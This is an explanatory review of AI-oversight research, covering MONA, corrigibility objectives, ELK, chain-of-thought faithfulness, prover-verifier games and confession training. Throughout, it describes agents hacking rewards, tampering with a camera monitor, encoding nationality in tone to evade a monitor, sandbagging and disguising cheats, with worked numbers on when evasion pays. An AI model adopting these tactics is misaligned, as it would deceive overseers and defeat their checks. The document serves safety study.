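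The other experiment simulated a recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever they are shown. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, but they also drifted when recommendations were random. Removing an incentive keeps people safe only if the agent's ordinary behaviour does little harm to the protected variable, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They point out that earlier proposals, including some meant to prevent reward tampering, relied on this condition without acknowledging it. In monitoring, the condition fails if ordinary training for speed makes the agent's reasoning unreadable.

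### Replacing later reward with an overseer's judgement

Much of an agent's gain from evading oversight comes later, from the work that it can then do undisturbed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this gain by making the agent myopic. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and the first author is the same Farquhar who worked on path-specific objectives. At each step the agent earns

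$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a), \qquad \gamma = 0$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the coding agent writes its own unit tests before it writes the program. A program passes weak tests more easily. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the test-writing step, so the agent learns to write weak tests. With MONA, the reward for the test-writing step depends only on the overseer's judgment of the tests. Similarly, an agent might be able to switch off a monitor's logging now in order to cheat an hour later. With MONA, the later cheating adds nothing to the reward for switching off the logging, so the agent does it only if it brings some immediate reward or the overseer approves.

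#### The three test environments

The coding environment closely resembles this example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests it passed. The team told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to show improvement.

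After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a working sort. It earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

The loan environment is more relevant to monitoring. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

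The ordinarily trained model scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and to reject applications described that way. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

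The monitor may have had little to do with this apparent evasion. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in its tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The result shows that training for outcomes can produce hidden reasoning that a monitor misses, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty from the monitor causes the hiding.

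In Camera Dropbox, the agent can tamper with its monitor directly. It moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole, earning 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and losing 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent is meant to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval did not learn to block the camera, but agents that looked further ahead did. When random errors were added to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to manage the task at all, which narrowed the range of how far they could look ahead and succeed without tampering.

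Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarised the data the team released for a neural network version. The ordinarily trained agent tampered with the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

A neural network might avoid tampering only because training never led it to try. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started the network from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this behaviour away about as quickly as it had trained the right behaviour from scratch. They also tested two agents that could rig auctions by taking turns to win, but the result was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion either.

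#### Where the approval comes from

The results depend on the overseer judging actions without seeing their outcomes. In the loan environment, the team tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The MONA model then learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries too, because a summary that swayed the frozen copy's decision earned more approval.

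MONA and Hudson's transformation both reward a myopic agent at each step for expected later success. Hudson learns this per-step reward from outcomes and wants it to be as accurate as possible, so his agent cheats as often as an ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfectly accurate approval in MONA would also make the myopic agent's policy optimal under the original reward, but they don't want that policy if the original reward is flawed. They want the agent to make only plans whose point its overseer can see, and they rank methods of approval as less safe the more those methods depend on outcomes. By that standard, Hudson's per-step reward is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. He accepts this because he relies on the monitor to catch the cheating.

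MONA leaves a gap that Hudson's method covers. According to MONA's main theorem, the agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent in their coding environment could still cheat by returning stored answers, since this takes only one step. If a monitor reads that step and an intervention cancels the step's reward, the agent again has a reason to disguise its cheating. Shorter steps help only if the overseer can judge each one accurately.

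#### What MONA costs

In these environments, the reward lost by using MONA came mostly from hacks. The MONA agent pushed in one box instead of two and made loan decisions without using nationality. In other settings, the lost reward could come from good ideas. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as the policy on which its approval is based, but it is not guaranteed to do as well as an agent trained in the ordinary way. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

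In the original MONA experiment, agents in Camera Dropbox received approval calculated from a known ideal policy, which real overseers lack. Heath replaced this calculation with two simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to tampering. In his best run, the agent never tampered but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and he ran most settings only once. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper. His experiment therefore leaves open whether MONA still works when the approval has to be learned.

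### Ranking honesty above the task

Indifference and interruptibility remove some reasons to resist shutdown, but they do not make an agent honest or ensure that its sub-agents inherit its goals. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), makes this objection and proposes an objective with five parts, each with its own weight:

$$U = \alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5$$

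The table gives an illustrative set of weights that satisfies his conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10. They are based on the assumption that the mildest side effect the designer wants to rule out scores −0.5.

| Part | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for a human's approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 120 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing | −1 to 0 | 80 |
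| Truthfulness | Sending no false messages | −1 or 1 | 70 |
| Caution | Keeping other measures of the world close to what they would be if the agent had done nothing | −1 to 0 | 60 |
| Task | Doing the job | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Suppose the coding agent considers telling its overseers that a cheating program is honest. The lie would lower truthfulness from 1 to −1, which would take 140 points off the agent's score. It could gain at most 60 points for caution and 20 for the task, so lying always lowers the total, however much the task depends on it. An intervention can still remove the whole value of the agent's task, so $L$ is as large as before, but $c$, the penalty for evading, now exceeds anything the agent could gain by evading.

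Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's decision or shut itself down, and each may know things the other doesn't. He proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then pursues its task. This holds even if the human makes mistakes. The assistant's objective is a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights that prevent a large gain on one part from outweighing a loss on a higher-weighted part.

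The truthfulness part has a gap, because the assistant earns the full score if every message it sends is true, even if it sends none. A coding agent could therefore hand over a cheating program without comment. Nayebi argues that the caution part blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. But a bad program in a test repository is easy to reverse, so caution may not help there. Applying his scheme to a monitor that reads reasoning would also require a way to decide whether a line of reasoning counts as a message and whether it is true.

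#### How far the guarantees reach

A real system would have to learn these five parts and would get them slightly wrong. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or causes a side effect by

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

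Each $\Delta$ is the margin by which the loss from one kind of violation exceeds the most it could gain. With the weights above, the margins are 20 for acting without approval, 60 for lying and 10 for side effects, so the first bracket equals one sixth. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the assistant falls short of the best policy, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned objective. Even with perfect planning, keeping the bound at 1% requires $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ to be at most 0.015, on a scale that runs from −340 to 200. The error must be that small in every possible situation, which is much harder to achieve than a small average error.

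The third theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to sub-agents, as long as each sub-agent inherits the same five parts. It requires every margin to be larger than

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest value of the weighted task reward. Whatever weights the designer picks, the ordering of the weights keeps the smallest margin below a fifth of $B_{\max}$. The discount factor therefore has to be less than $1/11$, or about 0.09. At that level, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as only about 0.08. In practice the theorem covers only agents that are almost myopic, and it has no counterpart to MONA's approval to make them plan.

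The same theorem guarantees that humans end up better off than if they had shut the assistant down at once, provided that every step of the task goes at least as well as the best possible single step. No step can go better than that, so the guarantee applies only to a flawless assistant with no errors in its objective.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent's objective. He proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements, but an efficient check exists for a limited number of steps. He reports no experiments and writes that his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The design also makes agents less useful, because a coding agent that waits for a human before every action will be slow.

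### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it requires | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, in Holtman's version | An accurate estimate of what each intervention costs the agent, and a small cost for tampering | The overseers' ability to intervene, since the agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking an intervention | Firmness under pressure, since a large enough bribe makes the agent drop the correction |
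| Safely interruptible learning | A learning rule that ignores forced actions when it values earlier steps | Training, which no longer teaches the agent to avoid places where overseers stop it | Cover against agents that already understand oversight and plan around it |
| Path-specific objective | A causal diagram, a default action, and a simulator or assumptions about what would have happened | The monitor's report, or whatever other variable the designer selects | Credit for useful effects that run through the report, such as feedback that improves the program |
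| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step without seeing its results | Later oversight, since the agent gains nothing from plans to undermine it | Good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee, and cover against deception within a single step |
| Nayebi's ranked utilities | Reliable measures of truth and side effects, and a human who approves actions | Human approval, the off switch and the truth of what the agent says | Speed, long-term planning if the multi-step theorem is to apply, and any reward for volunteering information |

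## Is it enough that the agent does not resist?

Most of these objectives remove the agent's reason to work against its overseers without giving it a reason to help them. An agent that hides nothing on purpose can still be opaque. The coding agent's reasoning text might omit what determined its decision, or the text might be complete and honest but the overseers might have no way to tell. Hudson's definition allows both cases because it excludes only the obfuscation that monitoring causes, and he warns that monitoring a willing agent well may still be hard.

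### Reasoning that leaves things out

Language models write misleading accounts of their reasoning even when nobody has given them a motive. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents this for naturally worded questions. A model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and justify each answer. The pattern suggests a bias that neither justification mentions.

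*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises many experiments that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In one early experiment, subtly biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, while the written reasoning was misleading about how the models had reached their answers. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and silently correct them, so a reader who followed the steps literally would not reach the model's answer.

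Models trained to reason at length do better, but unevenly. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who tested only harmful hints would greatly overestimate how much the reasoning text reveals.

Some of this unfaithfulness comes with behaviour that users want. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes tests in which researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning. If the model gives the right answer anyway, its text no longer explains the answer, but most people would prefer that to a wrong answer that follows from the mistake. The paper is mainly about models that settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. If the coding agent decided to store the expected answers before it wrote any reasoning, and then wrote a paragraph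 about sorting algorithms, it would mislead its monitor, even though it would write the same paragraph with no monitor present.

Hint experiments may make the problem look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so searching the text for a mention can mislead. Its experiments add a line saying a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and count only cases where the model switches to that answer. They use fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so they are better evidence about the hint test than about large coding agents.

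Incomplete reasoning can also be enough to catch a model cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes tasks for which a model has to write down its reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to. A standard language model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces its next token, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. An elaborate plan to sabotage a company's servers would therefore probably leave traces in the text, but storing ten expected answers in a table takes so little planning that it might not. The paper cautions that even on hard tasks, the written reasoning could include harmless parts and omit the incriminating part.

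### Reports that nobody can check

Overseers could ask the model whether it cheated. To train it to answer truthfully, they need examples where they already know the answer, but they most want to ask about cases where they don't. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can verify the answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the AI must in some sense represent the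 tampering. The overseers would like to add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same internal processing and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Developers can train the reporter on simple cases that people fully understand and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no correctly labelled cases of that kind.

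Labelling mistakes in the data favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and get 20 wrong, a perfect simulator of those people matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly honest reporter matches 980. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, considers the core difficulty to be learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

Hudson claims to help with only part of this. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that a reporter trained where people can check the truth would stay truthful elsewhere. Ordinary training makes this harder, because it rewards the agent for finding situations where the reporter is untruthful. If the reporter calls a cheat honest when the code is written in a certain style, the agent gets more reward for writing in that style, and training reinforces it. Under the transformed goal, the agent gains nothing from a false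 report, so training no longer pushes it to find situations where the reporter fails. Whether the reporter is truthful in the first place remains an open problem.

Even the adversarial part disappears only if the original reward does not depend on appearances. The override does not cover the people who score the agent, so they are in the same position as the customer in the earlier example. If they reward what they see on camera, the agent earns as much by taping a photograph over the lens as by keeping the diamond safe. The coding agent's reward comes from running unit tests, but developers often reward language models based on how people judge their output.

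### What Yampolskiy's arguments rule out

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that anyone can monitor advanced AI accurately. In *On Monitorability of AI* (2024), he argues that people cannot reliably foresee some capabilities of such systems. He bases this on the systems' complexity, the limits of human understanding, and his earlier arguments that advanced AI is unpredictable and unexplainable.

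His argument for unpredictability is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than any human. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption. If this is right, no monitor of human ability can predict everything such an agent will do. But a monitor usually sees an action before it takes effect, and judging a proposed action can be much easier than thinking of it. An engineer who could never have predicted the coding agent's program can still notice that it contains a table of stored answers.

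Yampolskiy also argues that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. A complete account of a network with billions of parameters would be too long for anyone to follow, and a shorter one leaves something out. This is a good argument against the possibility of complete understanding, but a monitor that only has to decide whether a program cheats can ignore most of what the network computed. The argument is a more serious problem for monitoring where people could not recognise the harm even if someone pointed to the relevant line, which is what makes ELK hard.

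Unforeseen capabilities are the most serious difficulty for partial monitoring. If the coding agent becomes able to break out of its test environment, overseers may learn this only when it does so. Whether that is too late depends on the consequences of a single failure. If the developer needs just one example to discover that the agent cheats, a monitor that catches only 30% of cheats has about a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten. But if a single missed action does irreversible damage, even a monitor that catches 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts.

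Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the monitor has a blind spot, it may miss the same trick every time, in which case the 97% falls towards zero. Yampolskiy's arguments make blind spots plausible in very capable systems, but they do not show that every harmful action falls into one. His arguments rule out a guarantee that monitoring will catch everything, though it could still catch ordinary cheating often enough for developers to act on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this case for using monitoring alongside other safeguards.

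### Answers that a weaker model can check

Several researchers have gone further than removing a model's reason to hide, and have tried to reward models for being easy to check. An early attempt with language models was *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI researchers trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and, later in training, became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

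Their remedy sets a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to estimate the probability $v$ that a solution is correct. The prover plays one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it should write incorrect ones that do. Let $q=1$ if the solution suits the role and $q=0$ otherwise. In the theoretical version, the prover's reward $r(v,q)$ satisfies

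$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \ \text{ if } v_1 > v_2$$

So a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one gets the higher reward. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest tricks, then train the prover against it.

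Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The contractors, who took no part in the training, also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and more often correct. The method worked when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool.

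The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested avoiding this loss by letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to rewrite its solution for a reader. Kim and Lee built such a translator. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions were right on 56.9%, while a prover trained by a method similar to the original got 22.3%. They note that the prover might have scored low partly because it did no private reasoning before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

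A translator is less useful for catching a cheat. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, regardless of how the solver reached it. If the coding agent stored the test answers, a translator could clearly and correctly demonstrate that the program passes its tests. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that they use legibility to mean how easily someone can check that a solution is correct, not how the model arrived at it.

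Kirchner and colleagues also tested what happens when they remove the two roles and reward the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round the prover eventually learned to persuade the verifier with wrong solutions, and they stopped once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. New verifiers generally took longer to fool, but the contractors' judgements did not noticeably improve, in what the researchers describe as a pilot study with design flaws. The two-role version avoids this problem by checking every final answer against a known correct one, but nobody has such answers for the questions that ELK is about. The researchers acknowledge this and hope that models trained to be clear on checkable problems will stay clear on others.

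### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that does not need correct answers in training. After answering a user, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and aims its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

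Suppose the coding agent earns 10 for an open cheat and 2 for a confession that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a true confession 90% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, the agent can expect a total of 11.8 if it confesses and 11 if it lies. Honest work earns 6, which is still less than cheating, so the confession reward does not make the agent behave better. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

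The method depends on true confessions being easier to get past the judge than lies. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to expect this. A model that cheated on purpose knows what it did and can point to the evidence. A judge can also check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. They claim only that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward, not that the judge can't be fooled.

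OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions. Confessions also worked when the model had written no chain of thought, so they might still work with models whose reasoning nobody can read.

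In another experiment, the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is the best evidence for the method, because the model had learned to fool the judge and confessed anyway. However, a wrong word count is easy to confess to, since the judge can check the admission once the model has made it.

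In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that the model became more likely to admit misbehaviour in most tests, but apparently less likely to in a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). The model was told in its prompt that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. Another weakness of confessions, which chains of thought don't share, is that their fixed format may bring out only the problems that someone thought to ask about.

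#### The objection from ELK

Commenters on the post by Barak and colleagues recognized the human simulator problem in this design. One expects capable models to confess whatever a person would have said after looking at the easily visible evidence. If the model replies that all is well, or presents something trivial as the worst problem, checking that reply is as hard as checking the original work. He thinks confessions will help with blatant cheating and early advanced systems, but much less with superhuman ones.

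He also gave a numerical example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering unaided, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a true explanation of the tampering and marking the confession down. The model does better to confess a few small faults and leave out the tampering. For honesty to be the better strategy, the penalty for concealment would have to be about 50 times as large as the loss from being misunderstood.

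One of the post's authors replied that the team was exploring judges with more computing time than the model they assess, and was designing the reward to heavily penalize a model for failing to report tampering. He argued that a model that cannot be sure what its judge will notice is safer admitting everything. This is reasonable as long as the judge can sometimes catch an omission, but if it never can, no penalty is large enough to work.

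Another commenter suggested that language models may already have something like an honest persona from pretraining, and that rewards could strengthen it even if some rewards were mistaken. A reply pointed out that random mistakes matter less than a consistent bias. When the judge rewards a true confession that a human observer would also have given, it rewards honesty and simulating the observer equally, but when the judge is wrong, it rewards only simulating the observer.

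#### When overseers act on the confession

The separation between the two rewards also holds only in training. Suppose that in use, overseers block the code when the coding agent confesses to cheating, and that the agent still values both rewards. Confessing is worth 1.8, because the agent loses the reward of 10, while lying is worth 6, because it works half the time and then brings 12. As with a monitor that overseers ignore during training, a model that understands its situation could learn to be honest only when this has no consequences.

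The author who replied thinks training could make honest confession a reflex the model cannot suppress, though the model might then try to fill its own context with material that leads to a false confession. He conceded that nobody yet knows how to stop this. Hudson's transformation might remove the model's motive to lie if the override also covered confessions. The cheat would then count for 10 whether or not the overseers blocked it, and confessing would again be worth 0.8 more than lying. Nobody seems to have tried combining the transformation with confessions.

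### Reasoning that lets a person predict the reward

To address unfaithful reasoning, Hudson suggests adding a term to the reward for how well a person, possibly with help from AI tools, can predict the reward from various steps of the agent's reasoning. He regards this as a complement to the transformation. Training for faithfulness alone may conflict with performance, so it is unclear what a model would learn from both pressures at once. The transformation alone does not correct reasoning that was unfaithful to begin with. He offers the idea in one sentence, without a formula or an experiment.

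One simple version would subtract a multiple of the squared error in the person's forecast:

$$R'(s,a_i) = R_M(s,a_i) - \lambda\,(\hat{r} - r)^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward that the person predicts after reading the reasoning, $r$ is the action's actual value under the original goal, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on prediction errors. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and a disguise that takes no effort, such as calling a table of stored answers "cached results". The transformed goal alone values the open and the disguised cheat equally, at 11. The person correctly predicts 10 for the open cheat, but takes the disguised one for honest work and predicts 6. The extra term then subtracts 1.6 from the disguised cheat's value, lowering it to 9.4, so the agent would prefer the open one.

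A penalty for failed predictions would also cover omissions that involve no false statement. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which a model gives no false cause for its choice, but nobody could have predicted the choice from what it wrote.

But a reader can predict the reward without learning how the agent earns it. If the coding agent writes "this program will pass every test" whenever that is true, readers will learn to trust the sentence and predict 10, and the text can leave out the stored answers. The agent might also come to prefer tasks and methods whose results are easy to forecast. Any reward of this kind also trains the reasoning text directly, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that this can make the text less faithful, though it allows that the benefits might sometimes be worth it. Hudson does not discuss these problems. A safer version might ask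 the reader to predict facts about the finished code that engineers can check, such as whether it works on inputs outside the test suite. (Penalising whatever a monitor reports would be a cruder way to train the text, and it gives the agent a reason to evade again.)

### Correction as the only goal

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that an agent's only goal should be to help people correct it, so that no other goal competes with this one. Such a corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal, the person it works for, the power to find and fix its flaws. Hudson instead adds corrigibility to whatever goal a developer chooses.

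Harms uses short stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince, to explain how ordinary usefulness is supposed to follow. When Prince asks for drawings of cats, Cora treats the request as correcting a mistake, namely that she isn't drawing cats. Ignoring it would weaken his ability to direct her, so she draws them. After several hours she asks whether he meant her to stop sooner. A coding agent of this kind would presumably tell the developer that the tests can be passed with stored answers, so that the developer can fix them. Under Hudson's transformed goal, the agent would use the stored answers and leave the monitor to notice. Nayebi's ranked objective penalises false messages but would let the agent keep quiet.

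Cora also keeps a journal of her thoughts in English so that Prince can read and search it. When her ideas about medicine become too complicated for him, she warns him that he may lose the ability to correct them, and offers to teach him some biology or to give up her more unusual beliefs. She does not reshape her thinking to make it more readable unless he agrees, because that might make a flaw harder to see. She writes her explanations separately from the entries that record her thoughts as they come. Many researchers similarly advise leaving a model's chain of thought alone and training any explanation as a separate output.

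Cora limits how much she reports because human attention is limited. After watching a bird through a window, she decides not to tell Prince what she thought about it, since the interruption might distract him from something important. An agent that reported everything would be nearly as hard to oversee as one that reported nothing. But an agent that chooses what to report needs good judgement about which of its own flaws matter, and its principal might never hear about a flaw in that judgement.

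Harms calls his definition vague and says that the stories illustrate what he wants, not how to produce it. Training would need some measure of whether people can actually correct the agent. If the measure is how well informed they feel, the agent could score well with reports that are pleasant, fluent and wrong. Harms relies on the goal itself to prevent this, because misleading Prince would make him less able to correct Cora. She won't even secretly cure his drinking, though she expects that he would approve afterwards. But Cora already has the goal. During training, someone still has to tell such an agent apart from one that has learned to make people feel in control.

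## Can misbehaviour that a monitor catches be trained away?

Under Hudson's transformed goal, the coding agent cheats as often as before, but openly. A developer will want to train this cheating away as well as block it, and the obvious method is to remove reward whenever the monitor reports a cheat. But the agent can avoid that penalty by disguising its cheats, so it again has a reason to evade the monitor. If the developer instead keeps the monitor's reports out of training, the agent has no reason to hide anything, but it still earns the full reward for each cheat and so continues.

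In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training a model hard against a monitor that reads its reasoning can produce misbehaviour that the reasoning no longer reveals. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites four other studies in which pressure from a monitor made reasoning harder to monitor.

### Five kinds of action

Hudson sorts a model's actions into five categories to compare ways of training it. Four cover unwanted behaviour: caught and punished, uncaught but punished, uncaught and rewarded, and caught but rewarded. The fifth is wanted behaviour, which is rewarded.

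Suppose the monitor reads the coding agent's reasoning, while a reward model (a network trained to score results) looks only at the finished code. The agent knows two ways to cheat. It can store the expected answers in a table or write a program that ends the test run early and makes it report success.

The table shows how four training schemes would classify the same 100 training runs when they assign rewards. The numbers are invented. In 40 runs the agent works honestly. In another 40 it stores the answers and admits this in its reasoning, so the monitor catches it. The monitor misses the remaining 20, in which the agent writes innocent-looking reasoning while storing the answers (12 runs) or using the early exit (8 runs).

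| Category (invented counts) | Penalise reported cheats | Ignore the monitor | Penalise reported cheats and update the reward model | Transform the goal and update the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught and punished | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Uncaught but punished | 0 | 0 | 12 | 52 |
| Uncaught and rewarded | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Caught but rewarded | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanted and rewarded | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

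With a penalty for reported cheats, a caught cheat earns 0. As in earlier examples, a disguised cheat earns 8 and honest work earns 6. The average over the 100 runs is 4. Training reinforces whatever beats the average, so at first it strengthens both honest work and disguised cheating. Once the open cheats have disappeared, the average of the remaining 60 runs is about 6.7. Honest work is now below average, so training starts to replace it with disguised cheating. A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would see them fall from 40 to zero and might well conclude that the penalty had worked.

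If the developer ignores the monitor, it still catches the 40 open cheats, but they earn 10 points each instead of being punished. This raises the average to 8, which is 2 points more than honest work earns. The monitor's record is now accurate, but training reinforces the cheating.

### Updating the reward model

The developer can also use the monitor's reports to correct the reward model. After the monitor catches the 40 open cheats, the developer trains the reward model to give low scores to programs that contain a table of stored answers. The 12 disguised programs contain the same kind of table, so they get low scores too, even though the monitor missed them. Hudson points out that these cases are especially useful to penalise. An agent that was only learning not to get caught would turn to them next, because they combine the same code with more careful reasoning.

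The eight early exits look nothing like a table of stored answers, so they keep their reward of 8. Once the other cheats have disappeared, the average reward across these 8 runs and the 40 honest ones is about 6.3, so training favours the early exit over honest work. The reward model gets no further correction, because it learns only from cheats that the monitor catches. Hudson therefore calls uncaught, rewarded behaviour "an absorbing state", a term from probability theory for a state that a process can enter but not leave.

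If the monitor sometimes catches the early exit, the outcome depends on whether the reward model learns to penalise the trick before the agent learns to hide it. Suppose the agent uses the early exit 1,000 times in each round of training, and the reward model needs 150 caught examples to recognise it. If the catch rate stays at 5%, the reward model gets 50 examples per round and has enough after three rounds. But training also reinforces the versions that the monitor is least likely to catch. If this halves the catch rate every round, the reward model gets 50 examples, then 25, then about 12, and the total never reaches 100.

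Hudson argues that an agent that perfectly understood both the monitor and the reward model would often do best by misbehaving undetected, but he is unsure whether a real model would learn to do this. A developer could also look for cheats in other ways, such as by having engineers read a random sample of finished programs. The agent's reasoning text could not mislead engineers who never saw it, although they might miss a well-hidden trick in the code.

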